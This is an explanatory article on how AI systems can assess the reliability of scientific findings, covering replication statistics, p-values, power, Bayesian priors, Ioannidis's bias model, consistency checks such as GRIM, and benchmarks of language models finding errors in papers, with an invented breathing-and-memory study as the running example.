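# How AI systems can judge the reliability of scientific findings, and how they should express doubt

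## What makes a finding reliable, and what judging it from first principles means

Scientists publish far more findings than any reader could check, and many of them do not hold up when other researchers test them again. A reader can now ask a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, whether to believe a finding. The model may defer, repeating what experts, reviews and meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) have concluded about the claim. Or it may judge the finding from first principles, by examining how the researchers ran the study, what numbers they got, and how much those numbers can support.

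Suppose a psychologist asks 20 people to do a short breathing exercise before a memory test and another 20 to sit quietly. The breathing group remembers more, by 0.67 standard deviations (p = 0.04), and the psychologist concludes that the exercise improves memory. If an AI system says only that the result is statistically significant, it is correct but gives little help to a reader who wants to know whether the finding is reliable. The word "reliable" covers at least six different questions.

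### What "reliable" can mean

Researchers long used terms for repeat testing loosely, often using two words for the same thing. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) set the first three definitions below. The Center is an American nonprofit that organises large replication projects.

- A finding is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the reported result. Someone opens the psychologist's data file, runs the same test and gets 0.67 and 0.04 again.
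- It is robust if other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar result. Suppose that leaving out one person who dozed off moves p from 0.04 to 0.15. The finding is then reproducible but not robust.
- It is replicable if new data give evidence for the same claim.
- It is true if the exercise does improve memory. A false claim can replicate: if the experimenter always gives the breathing group livelier instructions, every repeat will show the difference, and the breathing will have nothing to do with it.
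- It may be true but not of the stated size. With 20 people per group, only a difference of about 0.64 or more reaches significance. If the real difference is 0.2, every significant study of this size overstates it at least threefold.
- It may be true of these 40 people, say psychology students, and not valid elsewhere, for instance among patients in their seventies.

The Center also warns that a credible finding, one whose methods and precision warrant some confidence, can still turn out wrong.

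Real findings can also pass one check and fail another. The best evidence comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme that tested published claims from across the social and behavioural sciences. Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, compared its results for reproducibility, robustness and replicability. The correlations between pairs of these measures were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, so passing one check was a poor guide to passing another. The figure for robustness and reproducibility is probably inaccurate, because the choice of claims for robustness testing depended partly on whether they had reproduced. Education had the highest replicability of any field (63%) and the lowest reproducibility (25%), while economics had the lowest replicability (43%) and nearly the highest reproducibility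 (70%). These field estimates rest on few papers, so their exact order may change with more data. Still, an AI system that calls a finding "reliable" because it re-ran the analysis and got the published number has answered only one of the six questions.

### The numbers in a paper and the numbers in a forecast

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the exercise did nothing. If p = 0.04, about 4 in 100 studies of an exercise that did nothing would show a difference that large by chance. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.04 doesn't mean that the claim has a 96% chance of being true, or that a second study would probably agree. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) estimates that a finding with p = 0.05 has only a 10% to 25% chance of reaching significance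 again in a repeat of the same size, depending on the field.

Effect size is how large the difference is. Here it is 0.67 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which means the average person in the breathing group scores higher than about 75% of the quiet group, if scores follow a bell curve. Many studies instead report a correlation, r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. A Cohen's d of 0.67 between two groups of equal size corresponds to an r of about 0.32.

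Statistical power is the probability that a study gives a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. If breathing really improved memory by half a standard deviation, a study with 20 people per group would detect the effect about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 64 people per group. The invented study's power is close to the 0.35 that *The Certainty Bound* (2026) takes as a central estimate for social psychology before the field's recent reforms.

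A set of probability judgements is calibrated when the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the claims to which a model gives 70%, about 70% should turn out true. Judgements can be calibrated without helping anyone decide which findings to trust. Vu and Faridani give the example of a forecaster who assigns 30% to every study in a collection where 30% replicate. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish the studies that will replicate from those that won't.

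The forecaster who always says 30% lacks discrimination, the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. Discrimination is commonly measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. This forecaster has an AUC of 0.5, no better than a coin flip. Youyou and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.74 for a program that predicted replication from the text of psychology papers. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) rebuilt the program in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* and got 0.68, which rose to 0.76 after they removed duplicate papers from its training data and tuned it.

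The Brier score measures both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A perfect score is zero, always saying 50% scores 0.25, and the forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.21. Replication is hard to forecast by this measure. On 70 findings that other teams later repeated, Vu and Faridani report 0.220 for prediction markets, in which academics traded bets on the outcomes, and 0.216 for their own formula, which uses only the test statistics in the original papers. The formula does essentially as well as the experts, which means that much of what can be known about a finding's prospects is already in its reported numbers.

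### Three places a verdict can come from

A model may doubt the breathing study because of the evidence in the paper and its data. It can recompute p from the group averages, work out the power, and consider how the psychologist decided who did the exercise and whether a second memory test went unreported. Each of these bears on whether breathing improved memory, and a reader can check them all.

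The doubt may also come from surface features, such as wording, length, journal or field, which correlate with replication without being reasons for it. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* describes a statistical model that forecast replication with about 70% accuracy. The original p-value and effect size helped most, but accuracy rose further when the researchers added features such as the number of authors and the length of the paper. In the program that Mottelson and Kontogiorgos rebuilt, predictions correlated with the number of nouns (0.29) and of named entities (−0.45) in the text. Cutting nouns from a paper does not change the result of its experiment. A forecast based on noun counts may do well on papers like those it learned from, but it will fail on a field with other habits of writing, or on an author who has learned which habits raise the score.

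Language models associate scientific quality with rigorous methods, but also with a paper's type, field and writing style. *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, a technique that splits a model's internal activity into features a person can interpret. Descriptions of rigorous methods were associated with higher quality, but so were literature reviews, fast-moving fields and academic jargon. In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) had ChatGPT score articles for quality from their titles and abstracts, then compared the scores with the abstracts' style. Among 500 articles in clinical medicine, ChatGPT's scores had a correlation of 0.31 with the number of words per sentence, compared with 0.15 for Thelwall's own scores. The pattern recurred in many fields in a set of 99,277 articles, although the comparison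 cannot establish that long sentences caused the higher scores.

An experiment can test whether surface features influence an AI system's judgment of a paper by changing those features and keeping the science the same. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o-mini ten recent papers from the journal PNAS under made-up author names, with an affiliation either at Harvard or Stanford or at a little-known public university in the same state. The text of each paper was otherwise identical. Papers with the lesser-known affiliation received lower quality scores in the physical, biological and social sciences. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a quality score is not a probability of truth, so the size of the penalty may not carry over to current systems. The same method can still be used to test them, because a verdict that changes when only the affiliation changes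 depends partly on the affiliation.

The remaining source is other people's verdicts, such as a review article, a meta-analysis, a textbook, or the known opinion of experts. There is nothing wrong with relying on them. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Brown (2026), in *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed*, that he worked out very little of what he knows himself and depends on others even in his own area of research. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) makes the same point about scientists but is harsh about AI. It argues that scientists learn whom to trust largely by talking to one another, while models have only text, with fringe science mixed in. The researchers also found it easy to set up custom chatbots around a body of fringe claims. This objection applies most to relying on others' verdicts, since a model can recompute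 a p-value without knowing anyone's reputation.

A first-principles judgement must come from the evidence alone. A model that repeats the consensus may well be right more often than one that reasons alone, but it adds no independent check and will share the consensus's mistakes. One document can contain both evidence and a verdict on it. Suppose another laboratory has repeated the breathing study with 200 people. A first-principles judgement should use the new study's sample, the difference it found and its margin of error as evidence, but should treat the sentence "this effect failed to replicate" as a verdict.

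*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) contrasts letting an authority's judgment replace one's own reasons with a "total evidence" view, which treats that judgment as one more reason alongside them. The paper discusses people who rely on AI systems, but the distinction also applies to AI systems that rely on experts. A model can add the experts' view to its own reasons only if it has first worked out some reasons of its own.

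### Why no judgement starts from nothing

To recognise that a difference of 0.67 is surprisingly large for a few minutes of breathing, a model must know roughly how large such effects usually are, what memory tests measure, and how experiments tend to go wrong. It must also accept on trust that the 40 people existed. A first-principles judgement may use most of this because it is general knowledge that applies to thousands of studies and doesn't reveal whether any particular one is right. It may also use the base rate, the share of comparable claims that turn out to be true, provided that the model states it openly and doesn't let the name of the field influence the verdict unnoticed.

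Leakage occurs when a model's judgment relies on what it already knows about the particular claim. A model that read in training that a finding did not hold up can write a good critique of the methods even when its confidence comes entirely from that memory. Removing the authors' names does not reliably prevent this. Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could name who wrote six of their ten papers. The journal had published the papers after the model's training data ended, but preprints and press coverage had appeared earlier. The model stopped recognizing the papers only after the researchers altered the titles and abstracts.

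Newer evidence shows less memorisation. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it recalled each of 180 papers, and it answered yes for 14. When they asked for the main effect size, none of the values it gave was within 0.20 of the published one, so it had not memorised the numbers. It could still have a vaguer impression, such as that a line of research has a bad reputation, which a question about effect sizes would not reveal. The invented study avoids this problem because no model can have read its result. For real papers, a model's independence from what it has read is a matter of degree, and the practical safeguard is to demand reasons that someone who had never heard of the paper could check.

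### How often published findings hold up

The American defence research agency DARPA funded SCORE to learn whether people or machines could predict which claims would replicate. The project involved 865 researchers and drew claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. The teams used the original materials where they could, had their plans reviewed in advance, and used larger samples, with a median of 545 compared with 206 in the original studies.

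Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) gave a significant result in the original direction. Some papers supplied several claims, whose results may be related. Counting each paper once lowers the success rate to 49.3%, with about 40% of papers showing no significant effect and nearly 10% showing a significant effect that contradicted the original pattern. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but chance could easily produce that spread with so few papers per field.

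The effects were also smaller, with a median correlation of 0.25 in the originals and 0.10 in the replications. In standard deviations, the unit used for the breathing study, that is a drop from about 0.5 to about 0.2. A study with 20 people per group would detect a difference of 0.2 only about one time in ten.

Other projects found similar or worse results. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) cites a 2015 psychology project in which 97% of the original studies had significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. In preclinical cancer biology, 40% of positive results replicated, and the median effect was 85% smaller than in the original studies.

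Some of the decline in SCORE is expected because the teams selected only positive results, and results chosen for being high tend to be lower when retested. The sample was also not fully random, since it included only claims that some team had the means and expertise to test.

A failed replication does not prove a claim false. Tyner and colleagues note that the new sample may miss a real effect by chance, the replicators may make a mistake, or the two studies may differ in a way that nobody recognised as important. For example, if a 2009 study showed Americans a picture of President Obama, a repeat today could show Obama, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on what the original claim was about.

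A replication can miss a real effect by chance more often than it might seem. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. But if the true correlation is only 0.10, a sample of 545 detects it about 65% of the time. Failed replications are even less informative when they are small. For a result in experimental economics with p = 0.05, Vu and Faridani calculate that a failed replication of the same size raises the probability that the effect is close to zero only from 16% to 21%, while a successful one lowers it to 2%. A successful replication can still mislead, because if it copies the livelier instructions, it also copies the error they introduced.

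Even "replicated" has no single meaning. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions to their data and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the results of the original and the replication, which counts the original's positive result as evidence for itself. The lowest came from requiring the original effect to fall within the replication's margin of error, so a replication can fail because it found a larger effect.

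Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, go further and argue that replication rates cannot separate sound results from unsound ones. No two experiments are exactly alike, and one yes-or-no outcome per claim cannot show how much the experiments differ. If outcomes across a project had a correlation of only 0.10, SCORE's 274 replications would provide about as much information as ten independent ones. That figure assumes that all the replications share one underlying success rate, which Buzbas and Devezer call unrealistic for such projects, so it does not estimate SCORE's real precision. Their broader objection, that the 55% rate is an average over very different claims and does not describe any particular one, is harder to dismiss.

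AI judgements of reliability are mainly scored against replication outcomes, because nobody has a list of which claims are true. Errors in the replications therefore distort the model's score. If a system gives a true claim a probability of 80% and the replication happens to miss the effect, the system receives a squared error of 0.64 even though its answer was sensible.

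## How much a published result should raise belief

A reader who doubts that a breathing exercise improves memory should doubt it less after seeing p = 0.04. How much less depends on how plausible the claim was before the study, and on how much more often such a result turns up when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule combines the two. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

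posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe the claim before the study and the posterior odds describe it afterwards.

### What a significant result is worth

If the reader knows only that the result was significant, the likelihood ratio is the study's power divided by alpha. Alpha is the chance of a significant result if the exercise does nothing, and is usually 0.05. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues call the power-to-alpha ratio the "rejection ratio" in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* (2016), and want researchers to report it with every study design.

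If the claim in the invented study has a prior probability of 10%, the prior odds are 1 to 9. With power of 0.35 and alpha of 0.05, the ratio of power to alpha is 7, so the posterior odds are 7 to 9 and the probability is about 44%. Counting claims gives the same answer. Of 1,000 claims like this one, 100 are true and 900 are false. Studies of this size would give significant results for 35 of the true claims and 45 of the false ones, so 35 of the 80 significant results would be right. With 64 people per group, power would be 0.80, the ratio would be 16 and the probability would be 64%. Many researchers think power stops mattering once a result is significant, but it still affects how likely the result is to be right.

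Power depends on the expected effect, which should not be taken from the study's own result, because that result is what is in doubt. Using the study's difference of 0.67 gives power of about 0.54, a ratio of nearly 11 and a posterior of 55%. If the true difference were 0.2, the typical size in the SCORE replications, power would be about 0.1 and the ratio only about 2. Bayarri and colleagues advise assuming too small an effect rather than too large a one, because researchers tend to exaggerate the importance of the mechanism they study. They also warn against taking the expected effect uncritically from a meta-analysis, since studies that found nothing may be missing from it.

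### When negative results become positive

The 44% figure is based on the assumption that the psychologist ran one planned test and would have reported a negative result as negative. Ioannidis (2005) dropped that assumption in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. He defined a bias term, u, as the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive, for instance by excluding certain participants, redefining the outcome or reporting only some of the tests.

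If u is 0.2, a true claim gives a positive report with probability 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.48, and a false claim with probability 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.24. The ratio falls from 7 to 2 and the posterior from 44% to about 18%. Among the 1,000 claims, bias adds 13 positive reports of true claims and 171 of false ones, because many more false claims have negative results to convert.

Bias also limits what a better study can achieve. A huge study with no chance errors would still report a fifth of false claims as positive, so its likelihood ratio could not exceed 5, and a positive result could raise the probability of a claim with a 10% prior to at most 36%. The bias formula in the 2005 paper's table is missing a pair of parentheses, so a system should use the corrected version in *Correction* (Ioannidis, 2022).

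Different details of a paper should change different inputs to the model. Small samples and small expected effects reduce power. Testing many relationships with little reason to expect any of them lowers the prior. Flexible outcomes and analyses raise the bias term u, and financial interests or attachment to a theory may raise it too. In Ioannidis's example, a team tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia when about ten are really linked. With 60% power and no bias, a significant result raises the probability that a variant is linked from 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. If u is 0.1, the probability rises only to 4.4 in 10,000.

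The formula is ordinary arithmetic, but the claim in the paper's title depends on the values that go into it. A significant finding from a well-run, adequately powered trial had an 85% chance of being true, given a prior of 50%. For an underpowered early trial with prior odds of 1 to 5, the chance was 23%. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, objected that the argument is partly circular, because only designs that started at 50% or above ended there. They blamed the choice to count every significant result alike, whether p is 0.049 or 0.001, and a bias term that greatly weakens the evidence even at 10%.

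In a reply also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2007) answered that the formula works with any threshold, that many studies document strong bias, and that most findings from small or non-randomised studies probably stay below 50% even without bias. He added that a finding can be more likely true than false only if bias (u) is smaller than the prior odds, which is the general condition behind the 36% limit.

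Leaving u out does not remove the bias from the studies, but a single fixed u assumes that bias can produce p = 0.000001 as easily as p = 0.04. Dropping a few participants can move p from 0.08 to 0.04 but will rarely move it to one in a million. A fixed u therefore discounts very strong results too much, though it may be about right for the breathing study.

Ioannidis had also argued that findings are less likely to be true when many teams pursue the same question. Goodman and Greenland replied that more studies produce more false positives without raising the proportion of positive findings that are false. Who is right depends on which results the reader sees. If ten laboratories test the breathing exercise and all publish, each significant result still has a ratio of 7. If the reader learns only that at least one of the ten got a significant result, the ratio is about 2.5, because ten studies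 of a useless exercise produce at least one significant result 40% of the time.

Another objection is that claims do not divide neatly into true and false, because effects come in all sizes and few are exactly zero. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, simulated 5,000 published findings for each of Ioannidis's scenarios, with effects on a continuous scale, and counted a claim as true if its effect exceeded half a standard deviation. When effects followed a single bell curve around zero, the share of true findings fell from 85% to 76% for the well-run trial and from 23% to 22% for the underpowered trial. The true-or-false simplification therefore does not explain the low figures. The simulations keep Ioannidis's assumptions about priors and bias, so they do not test whether those assumptions are too pessimistic.

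Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) pointed out in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* that a finding is much more likely to be true if an independent study repeats it. If a second unbiased study of the same power also gave a significant result, the probability that the breathing claim is true would rise from 44% to 84%.

### What p = 0.04 is worth

The ratio of 7 is an average over all significant results, including very strong ones, but the psychologist's result of p = 0.04 is close to the weakest that still counts. In *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001) call it "an egregious mistake" to replace the exact value with "p below 0.05". They imagined a long series of drug trials in which half the drugs do nothing. Among trials with p close to 0.05, at least 23% of the drugs do nothing, and typically close to half.

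A p-value just under 0.05 is not especially common even when an effect is real, because a strong effect usually gives a much smaller value and a weak one a larger value. If breathing improves memory by exactly half a standard deviation, a p-value of 0.04 is about 3.7 times as probable as it would be if breathing did nothing. That ratio gives a posterior of 29%. Setting alpha to 0.04 in Ioannidis's formula gives a ratio of nearly 8, which is too high because the formula then covers all p-values of 0.04 or smaller.

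Usually nobody knows what effect to expect, so Sellke and colleagues derived a limit that needs only the p-value. For a claim that started at even odds, the lowest reasonable odds of "no effect" against "some effect" are −e × p × ln(p), where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 0.04 this gives 0.35. The inverse is a likelihood ratio of at most about 2.9 in favour of the exercise, which gives a posterior of at most about 24%. The maximum likelihood ratio is 8 at p = 0.01 and 53 at p = 0.001. Goodman and Greenland's complaint about counting all significant results alike matters most here, because doing so makes p = 0.04 look too strong and p = 0.001 too weak.

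The table shows how the answer for the breathing study changes with the method and the prior.

| What the calculation uses | Likelihood ratio | Prior 10% | Prior 30% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Significant", no bias | 7 | 44% | 75% | 88% |
| p = 0.04, true effect exactly 0.5, no bias | 3.7 | 29% | 61% | 79% |
| p = 0.04, best case under the limit, no bias | 2.9 | 24% | 55% | 74% |
| "Significant", u = 0.2 | 2 | 18% | 46% | 67% |

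The 44% figure leaves out both the exact p-value and the possibility of bias. The 24% figure uses the exact p-value but is based on an honest, planned test, while the 18% figure allows for bias but makes no distinction between p = 0.04 and any other significant result. A calculation that included both would give a figure below 24%. The prior matters at least as much as the method, since raising the prior from 10% to 50% increases the result in every row by more than 40 percentage points.

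The limit of 2.9 is a rule of thumb that depends on an assumption about how p-values are distributed when an effect is real. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* describes an alternative by Held and Ott that allows a ratio of about 9 for p = 0.04. A simple comparison of two averages cannot reach 9, because the ratio would be only about 4 even if the true effect were the one that best fits the data.

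The limit also ignores sample size. Vélez Ramos, Pericchi Guerra and Pérez Hernández call this a very serious defect for moderate and large samples in *From p-Values to Posterior Probabilities of Null Hypotheses* (2023). With 1,000 people per group, p = 0.04 would mean a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations. That result is far more probable if breathing has no effect on memory than if it improves it by half a standard deviation, yet the limit would still be 2.9. No formula based on p can correct a wrong p-value. If the psychologist checked the data after every few people and stopped as soon as p fell below 0.05, the true false positive rate was higher than 5%.

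### Why weak studies overstate effects

The breathing study needed a difference of about 0.64 to reach significance, so it could detect a true difference of 0.5 only if chance pushed the estimate upwards. With a true difference of 0.5, significant estimates from studies of this size would average about 0.85. If the true difference is 0.2, they average nearly 0.8, about four times the truth. Roughly one in twenty of them also points the wrong way, so that the breathing group apparently remembers less. With 64 people per group and a true difference of 0.5, significant estimates average about 0.56, so most of the exaggeration disappears.

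Published estimates can be exaggerated even when nobody has done anything wrong, because the significance threshold alone favors estimates that chance has inflated. In simulations by Neves and colleagues, low power, bias and a scarcity of real effects each increased both the exaggeration and the share of published estimates with the wrong sign. The largest exaggerations occurred when the true effect was tiny and chance pushed its estimate past the threshold.

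An AI system assessing the breathing study should therefore revise its estimate of the effect's size as well as the probability that the effect exists. If true effects in this kind of research follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best estimate of the true difference is about 0.32, less than half the published 0.67. The estimate shrinks this much because the study is small. With 200 people per group and the same observed difference, it would shrink only to about 0.6.

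### Where the prior comes from

Nobody has measured the 10% prior, which is the share of comparable hypotheses that are true, counting every one researchers test, even if the test never reached a journal. Replication projects do not measure this share, because they start from published positive results. If a model takes SCORE's replication rate of 55% as its prior and multiplies the odds by 7 for the significant result, it gets 90% but counts the significance twice. The 55% comes from findings already selected for being positive, so it is closer to a posterior than a prior.

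A field's replication rate can still help estimate what share of its tested hypotheses were true. Suppose half of its significant findings are true. If each significant result multiplied the odds that its hypothesis was true by 7, one in eight of the tested hypotheses was true. If bias had cut that ratio to 2, the share would be one in three. The same published record could therefore come from a field that tests more plausible hypotheses with poor practices or one that tests less plausible hypotheses with good practices.

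Working backwards can also make a single judgement less arbitrary. *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* discusses methods for finding the prior that a given conclusion would require. For the breathing claim to be more likely true than not, the prior must be above 12.5% with a ratio of 7, 26% with a ratio of 2.9, and 33% with a ratio of 2. A reader can then ask whether, before anyone ran the study, there was a one-in-four chance that a few minutes of breathing would improve memory, which is easier to debate than the final conclusion.

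### Can a model supply the prior?

One could describe the study's methods to a language model, hide the result and ask how likely the exercise is to work. How useful the answer is depends on how well models predict results they have not seen.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) reported an encouraging early test. It introduced BrainBench, a set of 200 pairs of abstracts, each pairing an abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a copy whose main result had been altered, for instance from "increases" to "decreases". Fifteen models, all now old, picked the original 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, so they must have been using the background and methods. The researchers found no sign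 that the models had memorised the abstracts.

However, choosing between two abstracts is much easier than predicting a result from nothing. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, some multiple-choice and others requiring a number or an explanation. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered between 14% and 26% correctly without web search, compared with about 20% for human experts. Removing the answer options from the multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy for models from essentially every developer, so part of the skill is recognising a plausible answer.

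For setting a prior, the results on confidence matter more than the accuracy. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered very feasible to answer that way. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of how they rated feasibility or their own confidence. In BrainBench, by contrast, models were more accurate when they were more confident. But Luo and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to the two texts, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate themselves. A model may hold useful information about its uncertainty that its stated rating does not convey.

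Models also do better at explaining how an advance might come about than at judging whether it will. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built questions from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. On advances after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time. It was right only 49% of the time about whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, while answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%. All six models were overconfident on these yes-or-no questions, and most leaned towards one answer regardless of the content. Such a lean would make a model's priors consistently too high or too low.

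People did better with the same background material, scoring 73% on yes-or-no questions against 52.5% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The comparison covered only 100 advances in AI research, and the participants may have half-remembered some of them. It shows that the questions were answerable, but it is weak evidence of how current systems compare with people.

The yes-or-no questions also concern whether a finding will appear by a certain date, while a prior concerns whether the claim is true. One question was whether researchers would show, by December 2025, that a certain type of drug strengthens opioid pain relief without worsening the side effects. GPT-5.4 answered no, partly because so specific a finding was unlikely to appear by that date. The finding did appear, but the reasoning was sensible, since a correct idea may not be confirmed by a given date if nobody has tested it.

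A good explanation for a forecast does not make the forecast better, and a model that repeats a forecast with a fluent argument each time may still be wrong. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 models to predict how changes to machine-learning systems would affect performance, sometimes with a model-written explanation of why the change should work. In one set of 72 experiments, the explanations reduced the gap between repeated forecasts by about 64% but left the average error almost unchanged. Explanations taken from a different run reduced the gap nearly as much. In another set, ranges that should have contained the outcome 80% of the time contained it about half the time.

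Current systems may do better than these, but higher scores would not show that they can tell true findings from false ones, because the correct answer in most of these tests is whatever researchers published. A model can predict a false result from the same habits and biases that made it publishable. In the earlier example, the 1,000 claims with u at 0.2 produce 264 positive reports, of which only 48 concern true claims. If journals print just those 264, a model that always predicts a positive result will score 100% without identifying which 48 are true. BrainBench has the same weakness. Given one abstract in which breathing improves memory and another in which it impairs memory, a model can pick the published one because psychologists who study breathing exercises tend to report improvements.

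The tests also don't show that the rejected answers are false. Luo and colleagues created theirs by editing abstracts, and many of the "no" answers in the study by Wu and colleagues come from altered versions of published claims. Nobody ran an experiment to check the altered versions. A model's estimates of typical effect sizes have a similar problem, because they come largely from published papers, which tend to overstate effects.

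A fairer test would use studies that are published whatever their results, such as those a journal accepts before anyone collects the data. Replications come closer to this than ordinary papers do. For now, a model that offers a prior should name the comparable claims behind it, give a range, and do the calculation at both ends. For the breathing study, a prior between 5% and 30% and a ratio of 2.9 give a posterior between 13% and 55%, before any allowance for bias.

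## Checking the numbers and re-running the analysis

The calculations so far assumed the psychologist's p-value was correct. Some papers contain miscalculated p-values, impossible averages or tables that don't match the text, and an AI system can catch some of these mistakes without seeing any data. If the authors have shared their data, the system can also re-run the analysis.

### Checks that need only the paper

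A t-test, the usual way to compare two averages, divides the difference between them by its standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary by chance. The result is called t. Papers print t with its degrees of freedom, normally the number of people minus two when there are two groups. Anyone can recompute the p-value from those two numbers. The breathing study had 20 people per group and found a difference of 0.67 standard deviations. This corresponds to t(38) = 2.12, which gives p = 0.04, the p-value the psychologist reported.

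Suppose the paper had instead reported t(38) = 2.05 and p = 0.02. That t gives a p-value of about 0.047, and rounding cannot explain the gap, because every t that rounds to 2.05 gives a p-value between 0.046 and 0.048. The psychologist may have used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. This would halve the p-value to about 0.024, which rounds to 0.02. If the paper mentions no such test, one of its numbers is probably wrong.

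The mistake matters even though both values are below 0.05. By the rule of Sellke and colleagues, p = 0.02 can multiply the odds that a claim is true by at most about 4.7, and p = 0.047 by at most about 2.6. A claim that started at a 10% probability could therefore reach 34% with the printed value but only 22% with the correct one.

The GRIM test checks averages of whole numbers. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the ratings add up to a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 0.05. An average of 3.47 is impossible because it would need a total of 69.4. But 19 people could average 3.47, with a total of 66, so perhaps one person skipped the question and the researchers didn't report it.

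GRIM becomes weaker as samples grow. With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so the test catches about four in five randomly mistyped averages. With 100 people, every ending can occur, so the test catches nothing. The same is true of 20 people if each person's score is an average of five ratings.

The mean and range of a set of ratings also limit its standard deviation. For example, twenty ratings between 1 and 5 that average 3.45 cannot have a standard deviation above 2.0. A related method, SPRITE, searches for sets of whole-number answers that would produce the reported statistics. Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* that such methods can expose inconsistent numbers but cannot confirm that anyone collected the data as described. If someone invents 40 memory scores and analyses them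 correctly, the results will pass all these tests.

A system should also check that a paper's text, tables and figures agree. If the breathing paper describes 40 people but reports t(35), three people may be missing from the analysis, and readers should know who was left out and why. Some versions of the t-test reduce the degrees of freedom when the groups vary by different amounts, so the system should check which version the psychologist used before reporting a problem.

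These checks are all simple arithmetic, and a language model should do them by running code and showing the result. Software could already do some of this work. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) cites earlier work on detecting inconsistent statistics automatically. A language model can also read the surrounding text to work out which numbers should agree.

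### How well AI systems find errors in papers

Finding an error is much harder when nobody has said where to look. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a test called SPOT from 83 papers dated 2024 or later, containing 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. Ten models received the full papers, including the figures, and listed all the errors they could find.

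OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the known errors (its recall), and 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error (its precision). No other model found much more than 10% of the known errors. The models rarely found the same error twice, and over four attempts at each paper, o3 found 37.8% of the known errors at least once. More attempts also produce more false alarms for a reader to check.

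Measured precision would be too low if the models had found real errors that were missing from the list. Specialists checked for such errors in a few papers in mathematics and materials science. In one paper, o3 reported a contradiction between two acid concentrations, but one described the acid before mixing and the other described the final mixture. Gemini 2.5 Pro found a real error in the same paper, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres. This was the only real unlisted error the specialists saw, so most of the reports counted as false alarms were probably counted correctly.

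SPOT is still a poor guide to how well models would check the breathing study. Of the 91 errors in SPOT, 37 are in equations or proofs and 27 are duplicated or manipulated images. Only 18 are mismatched values, and 4 concern statistical reporting. Performance varied greatly by type of error. In four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors and none of the image errors.

Results also depend on which papers are tested and who marks the answers. Zhang and Abernethy gave 245 withdrawn papers, mostly in mathematics and physics, to o3 and asked it for up to five problems in each. In 48.2% of the papers, two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 itself, both found that o3 had named the error the authors gave as their reason for withdrawing. With Gemini as the only judge, the figure would have been 80.4%. Both judges agreed that about 30% of the problems o3 listed were real, but no human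 expert checked those verdicts.

The file format also mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified the known error in 11% of papers when given PDFs and in 24% when given the LaTeX source, the text files from which the PDFs were made. A system that reports no problems may have failed to read the paper properly.

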